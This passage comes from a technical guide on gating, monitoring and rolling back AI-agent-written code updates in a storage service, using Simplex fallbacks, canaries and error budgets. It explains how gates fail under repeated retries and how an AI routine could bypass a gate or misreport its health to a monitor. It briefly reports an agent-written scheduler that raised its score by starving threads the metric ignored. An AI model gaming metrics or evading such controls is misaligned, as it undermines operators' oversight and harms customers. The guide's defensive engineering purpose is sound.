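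Qin and colleagues tested a sequence of gates, including a shadow run, on a simulated robot arm with separate modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. They prepared 42 new versions of these modules, 24 of them faulty. The first screening checked whether the rest of the system could still call the module, whether the module needed more permissions, whether it behaved like the old version, and whether the system could still recover from its failures. This screening stopped 18 of the 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 harmless ones.

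The other six faulty versions scored close to the pass mark. For example, one kind raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, but the check reacted only to a rise of 0.05. Qin and colleagues report that the shadow run or the monitoring after release caught these six. In a separate set of trials, the shadow run caught problems that isolated testing had missed, and these made up 40 per cent of all problems detected before release. Isolated testing found no cases of erratic retrying, which appeared only with live timing.

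They then estimated how often released modules would have behaved unsafely with some of the gates missing:

| Gates in place | Released modules that led to unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
| All | 0% |
| All except the shadow run | 6.2% |
| All except monitoring after release | 10.4% |
| All except isolated testing | 12.5% |
| Only the interface and permission checks | 16.7% |
| None | 40% |

The first and last rows come from full experiments. Qin and colleagues calculated the others from recordings of the complete system, and reruns of two of them differed from the calculated values by less than 2 percentage points. Screening may also have lowered performance. The robot completed 67.4 per cent of tasks with the gates and 72.9 per cent without them, but 15 runs were too few to confirm the difference.

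These results probably overstate how well the gates work, because Qin and colleagues built the faults themselves and each of the four kinds corresponded to one of the four screening checks. How often the system rejects harmless versions is also less clear than the first test suggests. In a later test under three sets of safety rules, the system stopped every faulty version but had an error rate of 54 to 64 per cent on another measure. The paper defines this measure as the share of faulty versions accepted, but later discusses it as a sign that the system rejected harmless ones. If the second reading is correct, the system rejected more than half of the harmless versions.

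### How many requests a canary needs

The canary release is the first gate at which customers depend on the candidate. Two eviction routines can't manage the same cache, so the candidate needs its own server, whose cache starts empty. Any new routine would look bad compared with one on a server whose cache is already full. The engineers can therefore start two new servers, one with the candidate and one with the current routine, and send 1 per cent of requests to each.

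Suppose 0.1 per cent of requests normally fail, and the engineers want to detect a rise to 0.2 per cent. The number of requests that each server must handle is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 0.001 and 0.002. For a two-sided test with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size, z₂ is 0.84. The first factor is then about 7.85, the sum in square brackets is 0.002995, and n is about 23,500. At 20 requests a second, that takes about 20 minutes.

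| Change to detect | Requests for each server | Time at 20 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rise from 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,900 | 2.5 minutes |
| Failures rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 20 minutes |
| Failures rise from 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.65 million | 23 hours |
| Hit rate falls from 88% to 87% | 17,200 | 14 minutes |

If the change doubles the failure rate, the canary limits the harm to about 24 extra failed requests in those 20 minutes, compared with about 2,350 if the whole service had switched at once. But the test will miss one such doubling in five. Raising the chance of detection to 95 per cent takes 38,900 requests, or 32 minutes.

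In practice, 20 minutes is too short. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often come in bursts. If every fault causes ten failures in a row, the engineers need about ten times as many requests, which takes more than three hours. The canary should also run for at least a full day, because one that runs only in the afternoon does not overlap with the nightly job. Even then, it will probably miss very rare faults. A fault that affects one request in a million appears on the canary server once every 14 hours on average, so the engineers would have to wait 42 hours for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A canary limits how many customers a fault reaches, but it does not repair data that the fault has already damaged.

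Engineers often want to look at the results before the canary ends. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns against repeatedly checking an ordinary fixed-sample test. The storage service can instead use a test designed for continuous checking, like the one Cao and colleagues apply, or a simple limit fixed in advance, such as stopping the canary after 100 failures in an hour. Lonkar also requires that the candidate not change itself during the canary, since the code in service would then differ from the code that passed the earlier gates.

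### Repeated candidates and a shared error budget

A gate that reliably rejects a single bad candidate can still let one through when an agent produces hundreds. Suppose a gate passes 1 per cent of bad candidates by luck. If the agent submits 200 bad candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. PolicySmith generated 500 versions in a single search, and if all of them were bad, the chance would be over 99 per cent.

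The engineers can limit this by setting an error budget for all the candidates together. With a budget of 5 per cent and 200 candidates, each gets 0.025 per cent, so the gate must pass a bad candidate at most once in 4,000 times. The chance that any of the 200 passes by luck is then at most 5 per cent.

If nobody knows how many candidates there will be, the shares can shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds the budget. Lonkar uses

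share of candidate j = 6α / (π² j²)

where α is the whole budget. With α at 5 per cent, the first candidate gets 3.04 per cent, the second 0.76, the tenth 0.03 and the hundredth 0.0003. The count must never restart, even after a rejection or a return to an older version. Otherwise the agent could get a fresh budget simply by failing.

Lonkar combines this budget with a correction for a biased evaluator. In the storage service, the evaluator is the cache simulator, and it is biased if it ignores some of the memory that a routine uses. The rule requires a second, more trustworthy measurement, such as a run on a real server, and calculates a cautious estimate of the improvement:

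L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

Here d is the average improvement that the evaluator reports on n fresh samples, and w is the average amount by which it overstates the improvement, measured on m other samples. The two square roots allow for chance in each measurement, and e and c are the candidate's shares of the error budget. All scores lie between 0 and 1. To pass, the candidate must have an L that reaches a minimum improvement on at least one main goal and shows no more than a small permitted loss on any ability the engineers want to protect. It must also meet all fixed requirements, such as limits on permissions, however high its scores are.

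In Lonkar's simulation, each campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. Harmful ones lowered the true score by 0.10, but the evaluator overstated every score by 0.25, so they appeared to raise it by 0.15. To pass, a candidate had to show an improvement of at least 0.05. With 20,000 samples for each measurement, the first candidate's allowance for luck is only about 0.02 on the evaluator's score and 0.04 on the correction. A typical harmful candidate therefore passes without the correction, at 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13, but fails with it, because L is 0.13 − 0.25 − 0.04 = −0.16.

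The rule without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while the full rule accepted none. About three campaigns in 3,000 should contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the uncorrected rule probably failed in every campaign where it could. This failure required a large bias. With an exaggeration of 0.10, harmful candidates appeared to make no difference, and neither rule accepted any.

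The correction works only if the engineers measure the exaggeration on the same kind of cases as the improvement. When Lonkar made the evaluator exaggerate by 0.05 on the calibration samples but by 0.25 on the real ones, the full rule accepted harmful candidates in all 3,000 campaigns. The storage engineers would make this mistake if they compared the simulator with a real server using only large objects. Bookkeeping takes up little of the cache when objects are large, so the simulator would look accurate but then exaggerate badly on the nightly job's millions of small objects.

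The rule also needs a lot of data. For a budget of 5 per cent and three tests, with a candidate that beats the pass mark by 0.10, Lonkar's formula requires up to 84,564 samples per test for the first candidate and 231,929 for the hundredth. With only 5,000 samples for each measurement, the full rule accepted between 53 and 76 per cent of the good candidates, depending on the bias. The formula also requires independent samples. The storage service has plenty of requests, but neighbouring requests are not independent. If the engineers counted each hour of traffic as one sample, the first candidate would need more than nine years of recordings. Lonkar notes that other formulas, which account for how much the results vary, can need fewer samples. No one has yet tried the rule on a real agent, so what it would require in practice is unknown.

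Small permitted losses can also add up over many releases. Suppose each new routine is allowed to lower a small customer's hit rate by half a point from the previous version. After ten releases, that customer could have lost five points, although every release passed. Lonkar therefore compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, which would limit the total loss to half a point. If the engineers replace the reference, they have to compare the new one with the old, and any loss they permit between the two counts towards the total.

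An error budget limits only the chance of accepting a bad routine by luck. If no gate measures memory use, the gates won't reject a routine for using too much memory, whether it is the first candidate or the two-hundredth. Using more memory also raises the hit rate, so an agent that keeps searching for higher scores is likely to find a routine that uses too much.

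## Building a fallback and deciding when to switch to it

Some faulty routines will pass every gate. A one-day canary, for example, will probably miss a fault that appears only in month-end traffic. The storage engineers therefore keep their own eviction routine loaded while the agent's routine runs, and a runtime monitor can switch between the two. If the agent's routine fails overnight, the monitor has to act without waiting for an engineer.

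### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has been a standard design for this since the 1990s. It began as a way to upgrade control software without stopping the machine. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes it this way and applies it to equipment that deposits thin films during semiconductor manufacturing.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A safe controller uses simpler, well-understood methods and may do no more than stop the machine. A monitor watches the system and switches to the safe controller when the high-performance controller puts the system in danger. In the storage service, these are the agent's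 routine, the engineers' routine and the runtime monitor.

The two controllers can produce different outputs. *Dependable system upgrade* (1998) calls controllers "analytically redundant" when they meet the same critical requirement in different ways. The two eviction routines will often choose different objects, and either choice is acceptable if the object has a copy on disk.

Lui Sha, who worked on the 1998 design, made the general case for it in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the result as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Foo, in lecture slides on the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, adds that dividing development work among several versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending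 on how they fit together. One simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going does help. The storage engineers would therefore gain more from testing one fallback thoroughly than from having the agent write three.

The monitor and the fallback also have to survive whatever disables the AI component. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network under Linux in one virtual machine and the monitor and safe controller in another, on the same chip. The monitor can also treat a late answer from the network as a failure. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) develops an industrial version of Simplex because formally verifying all control software is often impractical. The same reasoning now applies to large AI models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin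 and colleagues, 2026) makes Simplex the runtime layer of its research agenda for vehicles and robots that use them.

### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell proposed a method called the recovery block in 1975. The program saves its state, runs its preferred routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and tries an alternative routine. If every alternative fails, the block reports an error to the code that called it.

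The storage service could use a recovery block for each eviction. The agent's routine chooses an object, and the test checks that the object has a current copy on disk. If there is no current copy, the service discards the choice and uses the engineers' routine instead. This works because the service tests the choice before it removes anything.

A recovery block is less useful when harm builds up over many results. The agent's routine might remove only objects that have a copy on disk, so that each removal passes the test, while slowly emptying the cache of everything customers want. If the routine hangs before it produces a result, the test never runs, so the block also needs a timer. Restoring the saved state also can't undo delays that customers have already experienced. Simplex deals with these cases by monitoring the condition of the whole system and switching to the fallback while it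 can still handle that condition.

### The states from which the fallback can recover

The *recoverable set* contains every state from which switching to the fallback would keep the system within its limits from then on. Outside this set, switching no longer guarantees recovery.

A fallback works only if the system switches to it early enough. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second, needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Emergency braking prevents a crash if an obstacle is 45 metres ahead, but not if it is 35 metres ahead, however reliable the brakes are. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres before braking, so the monitor has to start reacting while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. In general, every state that the system could reach during the delay must still be in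 the recoverable set.

The set is often too hard to calculate exactly. Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm and estimated the region from which the safe controller could steady it. They used Lyapunov methods, a standard technique in control theory, which always give a region inside the true one. An estimate that is too small sometimes makes the monitor switch unnecessarily, but one that is too large would make it switch too late. They used a simpler envelope for a small rover because equations could not easily cover every danger. Such an envelope can limit speed and distance from obstacles.

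The storage service's recoverable set depends partly on what is in the cache. Suppose the disks can answer 500 reads a second. If the cache answers a share h of the requests, the service can handle 500 / (1 − h) requests a second. When the monitor switches, the engineers' routine starts with a cache filled by the agent's routine, so its hit rate may be only 80 per cent at first. The service can then handle 2,500 requests a second, enough for the 2,000 that arrive. At 75 per cent the capacity is exactly 2,000, and at 70 per cent it is about 1,670, so requests pile up.

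The cache improves as the disks supply popular objects again, so the service might recover from a hit rate slightly below 75 per cent. The engineers can still use 75 as the limit because it is conservative. If a bad routine lowers the hit rate by one point a second and switching takes 3.5 seconds, the monitor has to start the switch before the rate drops below 78.5 per cent.

### A hang at 2,000 requests a second

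Tan claims that if the switch to the fallback is bounded, reversible and corrupts no data, the combined system's worst case is the same as the fallback's. A simple test of this claim is a failure in which the agent's routine hangs while holding a lock that every request needs.

The monitor checks the service once a second and switches to the engineers' routine after three missed checks. Detection takes up to 3 seconds and the switch takes another 0.5. Requests arrive at 2,000 a second, so a 3.5-second delay leaves 7,000 waiting. The routine handles 2,500 requests a second, so the backlog shrinks by 500 a second and clears in 14 seconds.

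For an arrival rate a, a fallback capacity f and a delay d, the figures are

backlog = a × d

time to clear it = a × d / (f − a)

If the service has room for 10,000 waiting requests, it doesn't have to reject any. If detection takes 30 seconds instead, the queue fills after 5 seconds, and the service rejects about 50,000 requests over the next 25. Customers' programs may then retry. If retries raise the arrival rate above 2,500 a second, the fallback can't catch up, even though it is working as designed.

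The worst case is therefore the fallback's worst case plus the transition to it. Tan's requirement that the switch be bounded allows for this transition, but a 30-second limit would also meet it. The engineers have to work out the limit for their system, which here is 5 seconds if the queue is empty when the hang begins and 3.5 seconds if 3,000 requests are already waiting.

Even when the switch succeeds, about 35,000 requests arrive before the backlog clears, including the 7,000 that arrive during the hang. They wait 1.75 seconds on average. If the speed target is for 99.9% of each day's requests to finish within two milliseconds, it allows about 173,000 of the service's 173 million daily requests to be late, and one hang uses up a fifth of that allowance.

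### What the engineers have to verify

The backlog calculation depends on the fallback, the monitor, the switch and the load, so the engineers need evidence for each.

Engineers should measure the fallback's capacity under the conditions in which it will take over, starting with a cache filled by the agent's routine and a backlog of requests. A test with a cache filled by the engineers' own routine might show a hit rate of 86 per cent and a capacity of nearly 3,600 requests a second. Planning with that capacity would make the recovery look much faster than it is.

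The monitor must detect each kind of failure in time. A monitor in the same process as the routine could hang with it, so it needs its own process and reserved processor time. It should also take its own measurements, because the agent's routine could report a healthy hit rate while customers wait.

The switch has to work in the middle of a failure. If the agent's routine still holds the lock, the engineers' fallback routine can't start until something releases it. The fallback also needs the time each object was last used. The service should record those times itself, because if only the agent's routine recorded them, the fallback would start without them. The failed routine may also have left damaged data behind, which is a separate problem.

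The load can change after the engineers have verified everything else. If traffic grows from 2,000 to 2,400 requests a second, a 3.5-second delay leaves 8,400 requests waiting, and the backlog takes 84 seconds to clear instead of 14. At 2,500 requests a second, the backlog never clears. The agent's new routine can cause this growth. Its 92 per cent hit rate lets the same disks support 6,250 requests a second, so the company may accept new customers until the service depends on it. The engineers then have to improve the fallback, add disks or limit the number of customers.

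Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change how a system behaves, so that a Simplex design made for the undamaged system no longer works. In the storage service, losing one of two equal disks would cut the fallback's capacity from 2,500 requests a second to 1,250. The monitor's limits should therefore depend on the number of working disks.

### When the AI can change without a new safety argument

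The agent may release many routines over the years, and the company may replace the model behind it. Repeating the whole safety argument after each change would be slow. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026 draft) sets out when that repetition is unnecessary. In the paper's setup, an AI component proposes actions, a gate admits or rejects each one, and a verified fallback takes over after a rejection.

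The argument survives a change of AI under three conditions. The gate must define a set of permitted actions and limit the chance that the set contains *any* unsafe action. The AI must have no way to act except through the gate. And engineers must have verified in advance that the fallback keeps the system safe whenever the gate hands over to it. If these conditions hold, the company can replace the AI even during operation, and even with one that is trying to cause harm. The chance of a safety violation is then at most

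Γ + Σ ε(t) + η

Here Γ is the chance that the gate's representation of the system is ever wrong, ε(t) is the chance that the gate computes the permitted set incorrectly at step t, and η is the risk that remains after the advance verification. None of these terms depends on the AI, and a worse AI only makes the fallback take over more often.

The argument fails for many gates because they are certified to test each proposal separately, with a fixed chance of admitting a bad one. Retrying then has the same effect as submitting many release candidates. If the gate has a 5 per cent chance of admitting each bad proposal and its errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one in 10 bad proposals is 40 per cent. The chance rises to 50 per cent if the errors never coincide and stays at 5 per cent if they always do, but engineers rarely know how the errors are related. This can happen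 without any bad intent by the AI, since retrying after a rejection is a normal way to use these models.

A shared error budget is a poor remedy here because the gate makes so many decisions. At a hit rate of 90 per cent, the service evicts about 200 objects a second. A gate that wrongly allowed one eviction in a million would make that mistake about every 83 minutes.

The engineers can avoid the problem entirely for the rule that an evicted object must have a current copy on disk. The service marks each object once its copy is complete, and the gate lets the routine choose only among marked objects. This check is an exact lookup, so ε is zero, and the routine can propose unmarked objects any number of times. The remaining risk is that a mark is wrong or the fallback fails. The gate must also apply the rule regardless of the confidence the routine reports.

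It is harder to ensure that the AI can't go around the gate. A C routine running inside the service can usually write to any memory that the service can. The double-free bug in Dwivedula and colleagues' experiment would therefore have bypassed the gate. To prevent this, the engineers would have to run the routine in a separate process or in a restricted form such as eBPF.

Sometimes the gate can't tell whether an action is safe. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for this case:

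α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of permitting an unsafe action, β is the chance of blocking a safe one, and δ measures how well the evidence separates safe from unsafe actions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a crash erases the marks, and the remaining evidence gives a δ of only 0.1. A gate that permits at most 5 per cent of unsafe evictions must block at least 85 per cent of safe ones. Instead of relying on such weak evidence, the service can evict an object that is certainly on disk, or stop accepting new objects until it has checked the copies.

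The draft's results are mathematical, with no experiments reported, and they assume a single gate. Suppose a second agent is allowed to rewrite the code that schedules disk reads. Its new version might pass its own gate and still reduce the disks to 350 reads a second, which would cut the eviction fallback's capacity from 2,500 requests a second to 1,750. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews this problem in telephone and data networks, where several AI controllers share equipment. It concludes that existing research offers no unified way to assure decisions that are acceptable separately but conflict when combined.

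### The kernel's fallback in Linux

Linux has a fallback of this kind for custom schedulers, which it accepts through a framework called sched_ext. *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026) reports that if a custom scheduler causes an error or stalls a program that is ready to run, the kernel unloads that scheduler and returns to the default one. The default is part of the kernel, so an agent that can only load custom schedulers can't edit it. It is also a complete scheduler, so the machine keeps working after the switch.

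But a scheduler can perform terribly without causing an error or a stall. Sysman and colleagues ran a database alongside batch jobs on the same processors. Under the default scheduler, the slowest 1 per cent of database requests took at least 18 milliseconds. They took at least 4.4 seconds under a custom scheduler that gave every task long turns, and more than 10 seconds under the standard example scheduler supplied with sched_ext. These are medians of three runs, so the kernel evidently kept both the custom and example schedulers loaded. Every program eventually got a turn, and the kernel's check does not cover whether customers wait too long.

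Unfair scheduling can go unnoticed in the same way. In another test, an AI agent wrote a scheduler that increased the output of batch jobs by nearly stopping threads that compute briefly and then sleep. The score didn't count those threads' work. A kernel's check for stalled programs may not trigger in this case, because the threads still run occasionally.

Sysman and colleagues built Polymorph, in which an AI agent writes one flexible policy and a small conventional program, the tuner, that adjusts the policy every two seconds. No language model runs once the agent has written them. One version of Polymorph manages the page cache, which holds recently used file data in memory, and another schedules programs. Polymorph relies on the kernel to protect it from errors and stalls, but the experiments measure performance and do not test that protection.

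The page-cache tuner has its own performance fallback. It tries one change at a time and keeps it only if throughput rises by more than 4 per cent in two successive measurements. If performance falls below 95 per cent of the best level so far, it restores the best settings. On traffic that the agent had not seen, this version raised throughput by 8.4 per cent on average over the Linux default, compared with 4.2 per cent for the best existing policy. The scheduling tuner chooses among three settings based on how busy the processors are and how long programs run after waking. It reacted to new workloads within 2.5 seconds, but it never measures how long requests take, so neither it nor the kernel would necessarily detect a delay caused by the wrong setting.

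The agent also wrote the tuner, so the tuner needs a separate check before it can count as a verified fallback. The storage service's monitor would need limits on waiting time and on each customer's hit rate as well as a check for hangs.

### Switching early or late

A monitor that switches to the fallback early leaves a smaller backlog but reacts to more false alarms. Suppose chance events such as network delays cause a healthy service to start missing checks about once in every 10,000, and each missed check has a 10 per cent chance of being followed by another.

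| Missed checks before the switch | Longest delay | Requests waiting | False switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 seconds | 3,000 | About 9 a day |
| 2 | 2.5 seconds | 5,000 | About 1 a day |
| 3 | 3.5 seconds | 7,000 | About 1 every 12 days |
| 4 | 4.5 seconds | 9,000 | About 1 every 4 months |
| 5 | 5.5 seconds | 11,000 (too many) | About 1 every 3 years |

Waiting for five missed checks would overflow the queue. Waiting for four works only if fewer than about 1,000 requests are already in the queue when the hang begins. Waiting for three leaves more room in the queue but causes a false switch every couple of weeks.

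Whether a false switch every 12 days is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If the agent's routine has a hit rate of 88 per cent and the engineers' routine 86, an unnecessary hour on the fallback adds 144,000 disk reads, which the disks can handle. The same rate would be much worse for a car whose only fallback is an emergency stop. The monitor can therefore switch earlier when the fallback is more capable.

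The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, and suggest methods such as hysteresis, which sets a stricter limit for returning to the neural network than for leaving it. This suits a pendulum, because a push that the network can't handle soon passes, but a bug in an eviction routine stays until someone fixes it. If the monitor restored the routine a minute later and it hung again, another 35,000 requests would be late, and the cycle could repeat all night. The storage monitor should therefore switch to the fallback automatically but leave the switch back to an engineer. The engineer can reverse a false switch in the morning, while a routine that really failed has to go through the gates again as a new candidate.

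### A simple fallback or a capable one

Simple code is easier to verify, but the simplest fallback may be unable to keep up with requests. A routine that removes objects in the order they arrived takes only a few lines. But if its hit rate were 70 per cent, the service could handle only about 1,670 requests a second, and the backlog from a hang would grow until the queue overflowed. The engineers' LRU or LFU routine is longer, but it can keep up. Behind it, they could keep a second, cruder fallback that rejects some requests at once so that the rest get prompt answers.

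A very cautious fallback can also make a system nearly useless. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, simulated a self-driving car whose AI failed to see a parked obstacle. They tested an existing design, Perception Simplex, which uses a verified laser-based detector and stops the car if the AI misses something close. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the AI alone crashed in all 10 runs, and Perception Simplex prevented every crash. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the AI alone finished all 10 runs safely, but Perception Simplex stopped the car so often that it finished only one.

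Bansal and colleagues lessen this drawback by having the safety layer report which limit the AI's action violated, so that the AI can propose another. The safety layer checks the new action and uses its own if that one is also unsafe. In a second simulator, where the AI could plan again, the car finished 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its own lane. The storage service could do the same when the agent's routine chooses an object with no copy on disk. If the list of permitted objects is exact, a second attempt adds no risk, but the engineers should limit the number of attempts to save time.

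The other change is more controversial because safety standards prohibit it. The verified layer uses one of the AI's outputs, the position of the lane markings, to determine whether an obstacle is in the car's way. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car slows down gently instead of braking hard. This raised completed runs from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10, with no collisions. The runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the AI alone.

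The safety layer may use an AI output only if that output is independent of the function the layer guards. In this model, lane detection and obstacle detection don't rely on each other's results, so a layer that guards obstacle detection may use lane detection. It may not use an output that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault could then cause errors in both the AI and its safety check. Bansal and colleagues also argue that relying on lane detection adds no new requirement, because a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes.

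The exchange does add risk when lane and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes an accident directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The chance of an accident is then

| Design | Chance of an accident when both fail | With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
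| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 70% |
| AI alone | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 90% |

The example values are illustrative. Neither design guarantees safety in this case, and the simulations assumed correct lane detection, so they don't show how often the case would arise. Lane and obstacle detection also use the same sensors, so a single bad input might affect both.

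Under the rule, the engineers' routine for the storage service must not use the popularity scores that guide the agent's routine. It could use a separate model that recognises the nightly job's requests and keeps those objects out of the cache. But the argument about brakes doesn't apply here, because the service can run without that model. The engineers would have to show that the fallback can still handle 2,000 requests a second when the model labels every request wrongly.

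## When returning to the old version fails

Switching to the engineers' routine can still leave customers with damaged objects or double charges, even if the routine is loaded, correct and fast enough. Restoring old code changes what the service does next, but it doesn't repair what the bad version has already written, sent or deleted. It also doesn't help if the old version has the same fault.

### Data that the old version cannot read

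An eviction routine never touches the stored copies, so take a riskier change. Suppose an engineer approves a rewrite of the code that writes objects to disk. In the old format, a record contains the object's length and then its contents. An object containing the word HELLO becomes

5 | HELLO

The new version can compress objects, so it adds a field for the compression method, with 0 for none:

5 | 0 | HELLO

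If the new version then fails and the service returns to the old one, the old code reads the length, takes the next five characters and gives the customer 0HELL. It reports no error, because it found a length and enough characters. If the customer edits that object and saves it again, the damage becomes permanent.

Engineers can catch records the old version can't read before the release by requiring a test in which the new version writes a few thousand records and the old version reads them back. A format number at the start of every record also helps if the old code already checks it, because the code can then reject records in a format it can't read.

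Suppose nobody ran that gate and the new version runs for six hours. If 100 of the 2,000 requests a second are writes, the disks then hold 2.16 million records in the new format. A program that converts 1,000 records a second needs 36 minutes to change them back, and customers can't read a record until it is converted.

With a *two-way migration*, the engineers write and test both conversions in advance. A safer order avoids the 36 minutes. They first release a version of the old code that reads both formats but still writes the old one, and make that version the fallback. They let the new version write the new format only after that. This takes an extra release, and they have to verify the fallback again because they have changed it.

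A snapshot, a copy of all the data from just before the release, needs no conversion. But restoring it discards the 2.16 million writes that customers have made since. The service can keep a log of those writes and replay it, which takes another 36 minutes at the same speed. The snapshot and the log also take up disk space.

The third method is to keep both versions running. *Mvedsua* (Pina, Andronidis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that copies the running program and converts the copy's data while the original continues to serve customers. The copy then works through the requests it missed. After that, both versions process the same requests, and the system compares what they do. At first, customers get only the old version's answers, and operators can discard the new version without losing any data. Later, customers get the new version's answers, while the old version keeps processing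 the same requests so that its data stays current in its own format.

In the paper's example, a program stores values under names, and its new version also records whether each value is text, a number or a date. If a customer stores a balance as text, the system can translate the request for the old version. If the customer stores it as a number, the old version has no equivalent, so the two sets of data no longer match and the system shuts the old version down. The fallback disappears the first time someone uses the new feature. Operators can delay this by keeping the old version in charge for longer, but nobody can use the feature during that time.

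Running two versions at once also slows the service. In tests on three widely used servers, Pina and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 3 to 9 per cent in normal operation and 25 to 52 per cent while both versions ran. If the same losses applied to a service that can handle 2,500 requests a second, it could handle only 1,200 to 1,875 while running both versions. That is fewer than the 2,000 that arrive, so the engineers would have to add servers first. Running both versions does avoid the pause needed to save and reload data, which took 28 seconds for 10 gigabytes in an earlier experiment that the paper cites.

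The method also protects data in memory much better than it protects files. Both versions share one set of files, and only the version in charge writes to them. For a new disk format, the storage engineers would still need the two-way migration, or they could write every object in both formats, which would take up to twice the disk space.

### Why no program can check every switch

*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) showed that no tool can determine, for all programs, whether switching between two versions is safe. In the paper, a change is valid if the running program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself.

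Whether a switch between versions is valid is undecidable. For any program P, one can build a switch after which the service first runs P, in a mode that the new version never enters by itself, and moves to the new version's normal starting state only if P finishes. The switch is valid exactly when P finishes. A tool that could judge every switch could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rollback is also a change of version, so the same limit applies to it.

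The definition also has practical problems. Hayden, Magill and colleagues, in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, give the example of a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from one machine. If a machine is over the limit at the time of the switch and never disconnects, the server never reaches a state that the new version allows. The definition therefore rejects this update, even though users want to keep those connections, but accepts an update that disconnects everybody.

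Their alternative is to have engineers write down what a customer should experience, for example that a customer who stores a value before the switch reads the same value back after it. A tool merges the old and new versions into one program and checks that the statement holds whenever the switch happens at a permitted moment. On updates to Redis and some smaller programs, checking took about four times as long as it did for a single version, and it found mistakes the researchers had made by accident and others they had planted. The method handles only programs that do one thing at a time, and it leaves out the networking code. Still, the storage engineers could use the same statement for a switch back to the old version, and would have caught 0HELL.

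### Messages, payments and deletions

Suppose an agent rewrites the billing code, and the new version charges 3,000 customers $4 twice. Returning to the old version stops further double charges but leaves $12,000 to refund. The refund is a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. If the double charge overdrew a customer's account, the customer may still owe the bank a fee.

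If the refund program crashes halfway and restarts, it could pay some customers twice. Each refund should therefore carry the number of the charge it offsets, so that the payment system can reject a second refund for the same charge. The engineers have to write and test the refund program before the release, even though the fault it corrects may never happen.

Engineers can compensate for a faulty message only by sending a correction, and people may already have acted on the first message. The engineers can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that a fault caught in that time does no harm, but then every message arrives ten minutes late.

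A deletion cannot be undone unless a copy exists. The service can hide deleted objects from customers for a week before removing them from disk. If customers delete 50 objects a second, averaging 100 kilobytes each, a week of hidden objects takes up about 3 terabytes. Customers with a right to immediate erasure need an exception, which the agent should not be able to use.

Counting outside actions gives an early warning. If the billing code normally sends 40 charges a minute and a new version sends 80, the monitor can stop the new version before anyone complains. During the canary, the engineers can also send the charges to a queue for a person to approve.

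Lonkar recommends preparing a complete recovery package for every change and testing it as a procedure. For the storage service it might contain the following:

| Part of the package | In the storage service |
|---|---|
| Earlier configuration | The engineers' code and its settings |
| Data compatibility | Which record formats each version can read and write |
| Versions of tools and interfaces | The disk library and the interface that the old code expects |
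| Feature flags | Whether compression is on |
| Routing | Which servers and customers each version was serving |
| Migration steps | The tested program that converts records back |

The package also covers snapshots or reversible migrations for stored data, and compensating actions for outside systems. Lonkar wants engineers to identify irreversible actions before they enable a change, and to put stricter controls on those actions.

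*Feature flags*, which turn parts of a program on or off, are easy to forget because they are stored outside the code. Suppose the new version uses flag 7 to mean "compress this object", while the old code still contains a retired function that flag 7 once switched on. Removing the new code but leaving the flag set would start the retired function on every server. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had a failure of this kind in August 2012. One server still ran old code and was sending unintended orders. Engineers removed the new code from the other servers, which made matters worse because the old code there then responded to the same flag. Two simple precautions are never to reuse a flag and to delete retired code. In an emergency, engineers should restore code and flags together. If they can't, they should stop the affected requests before restoring the code.

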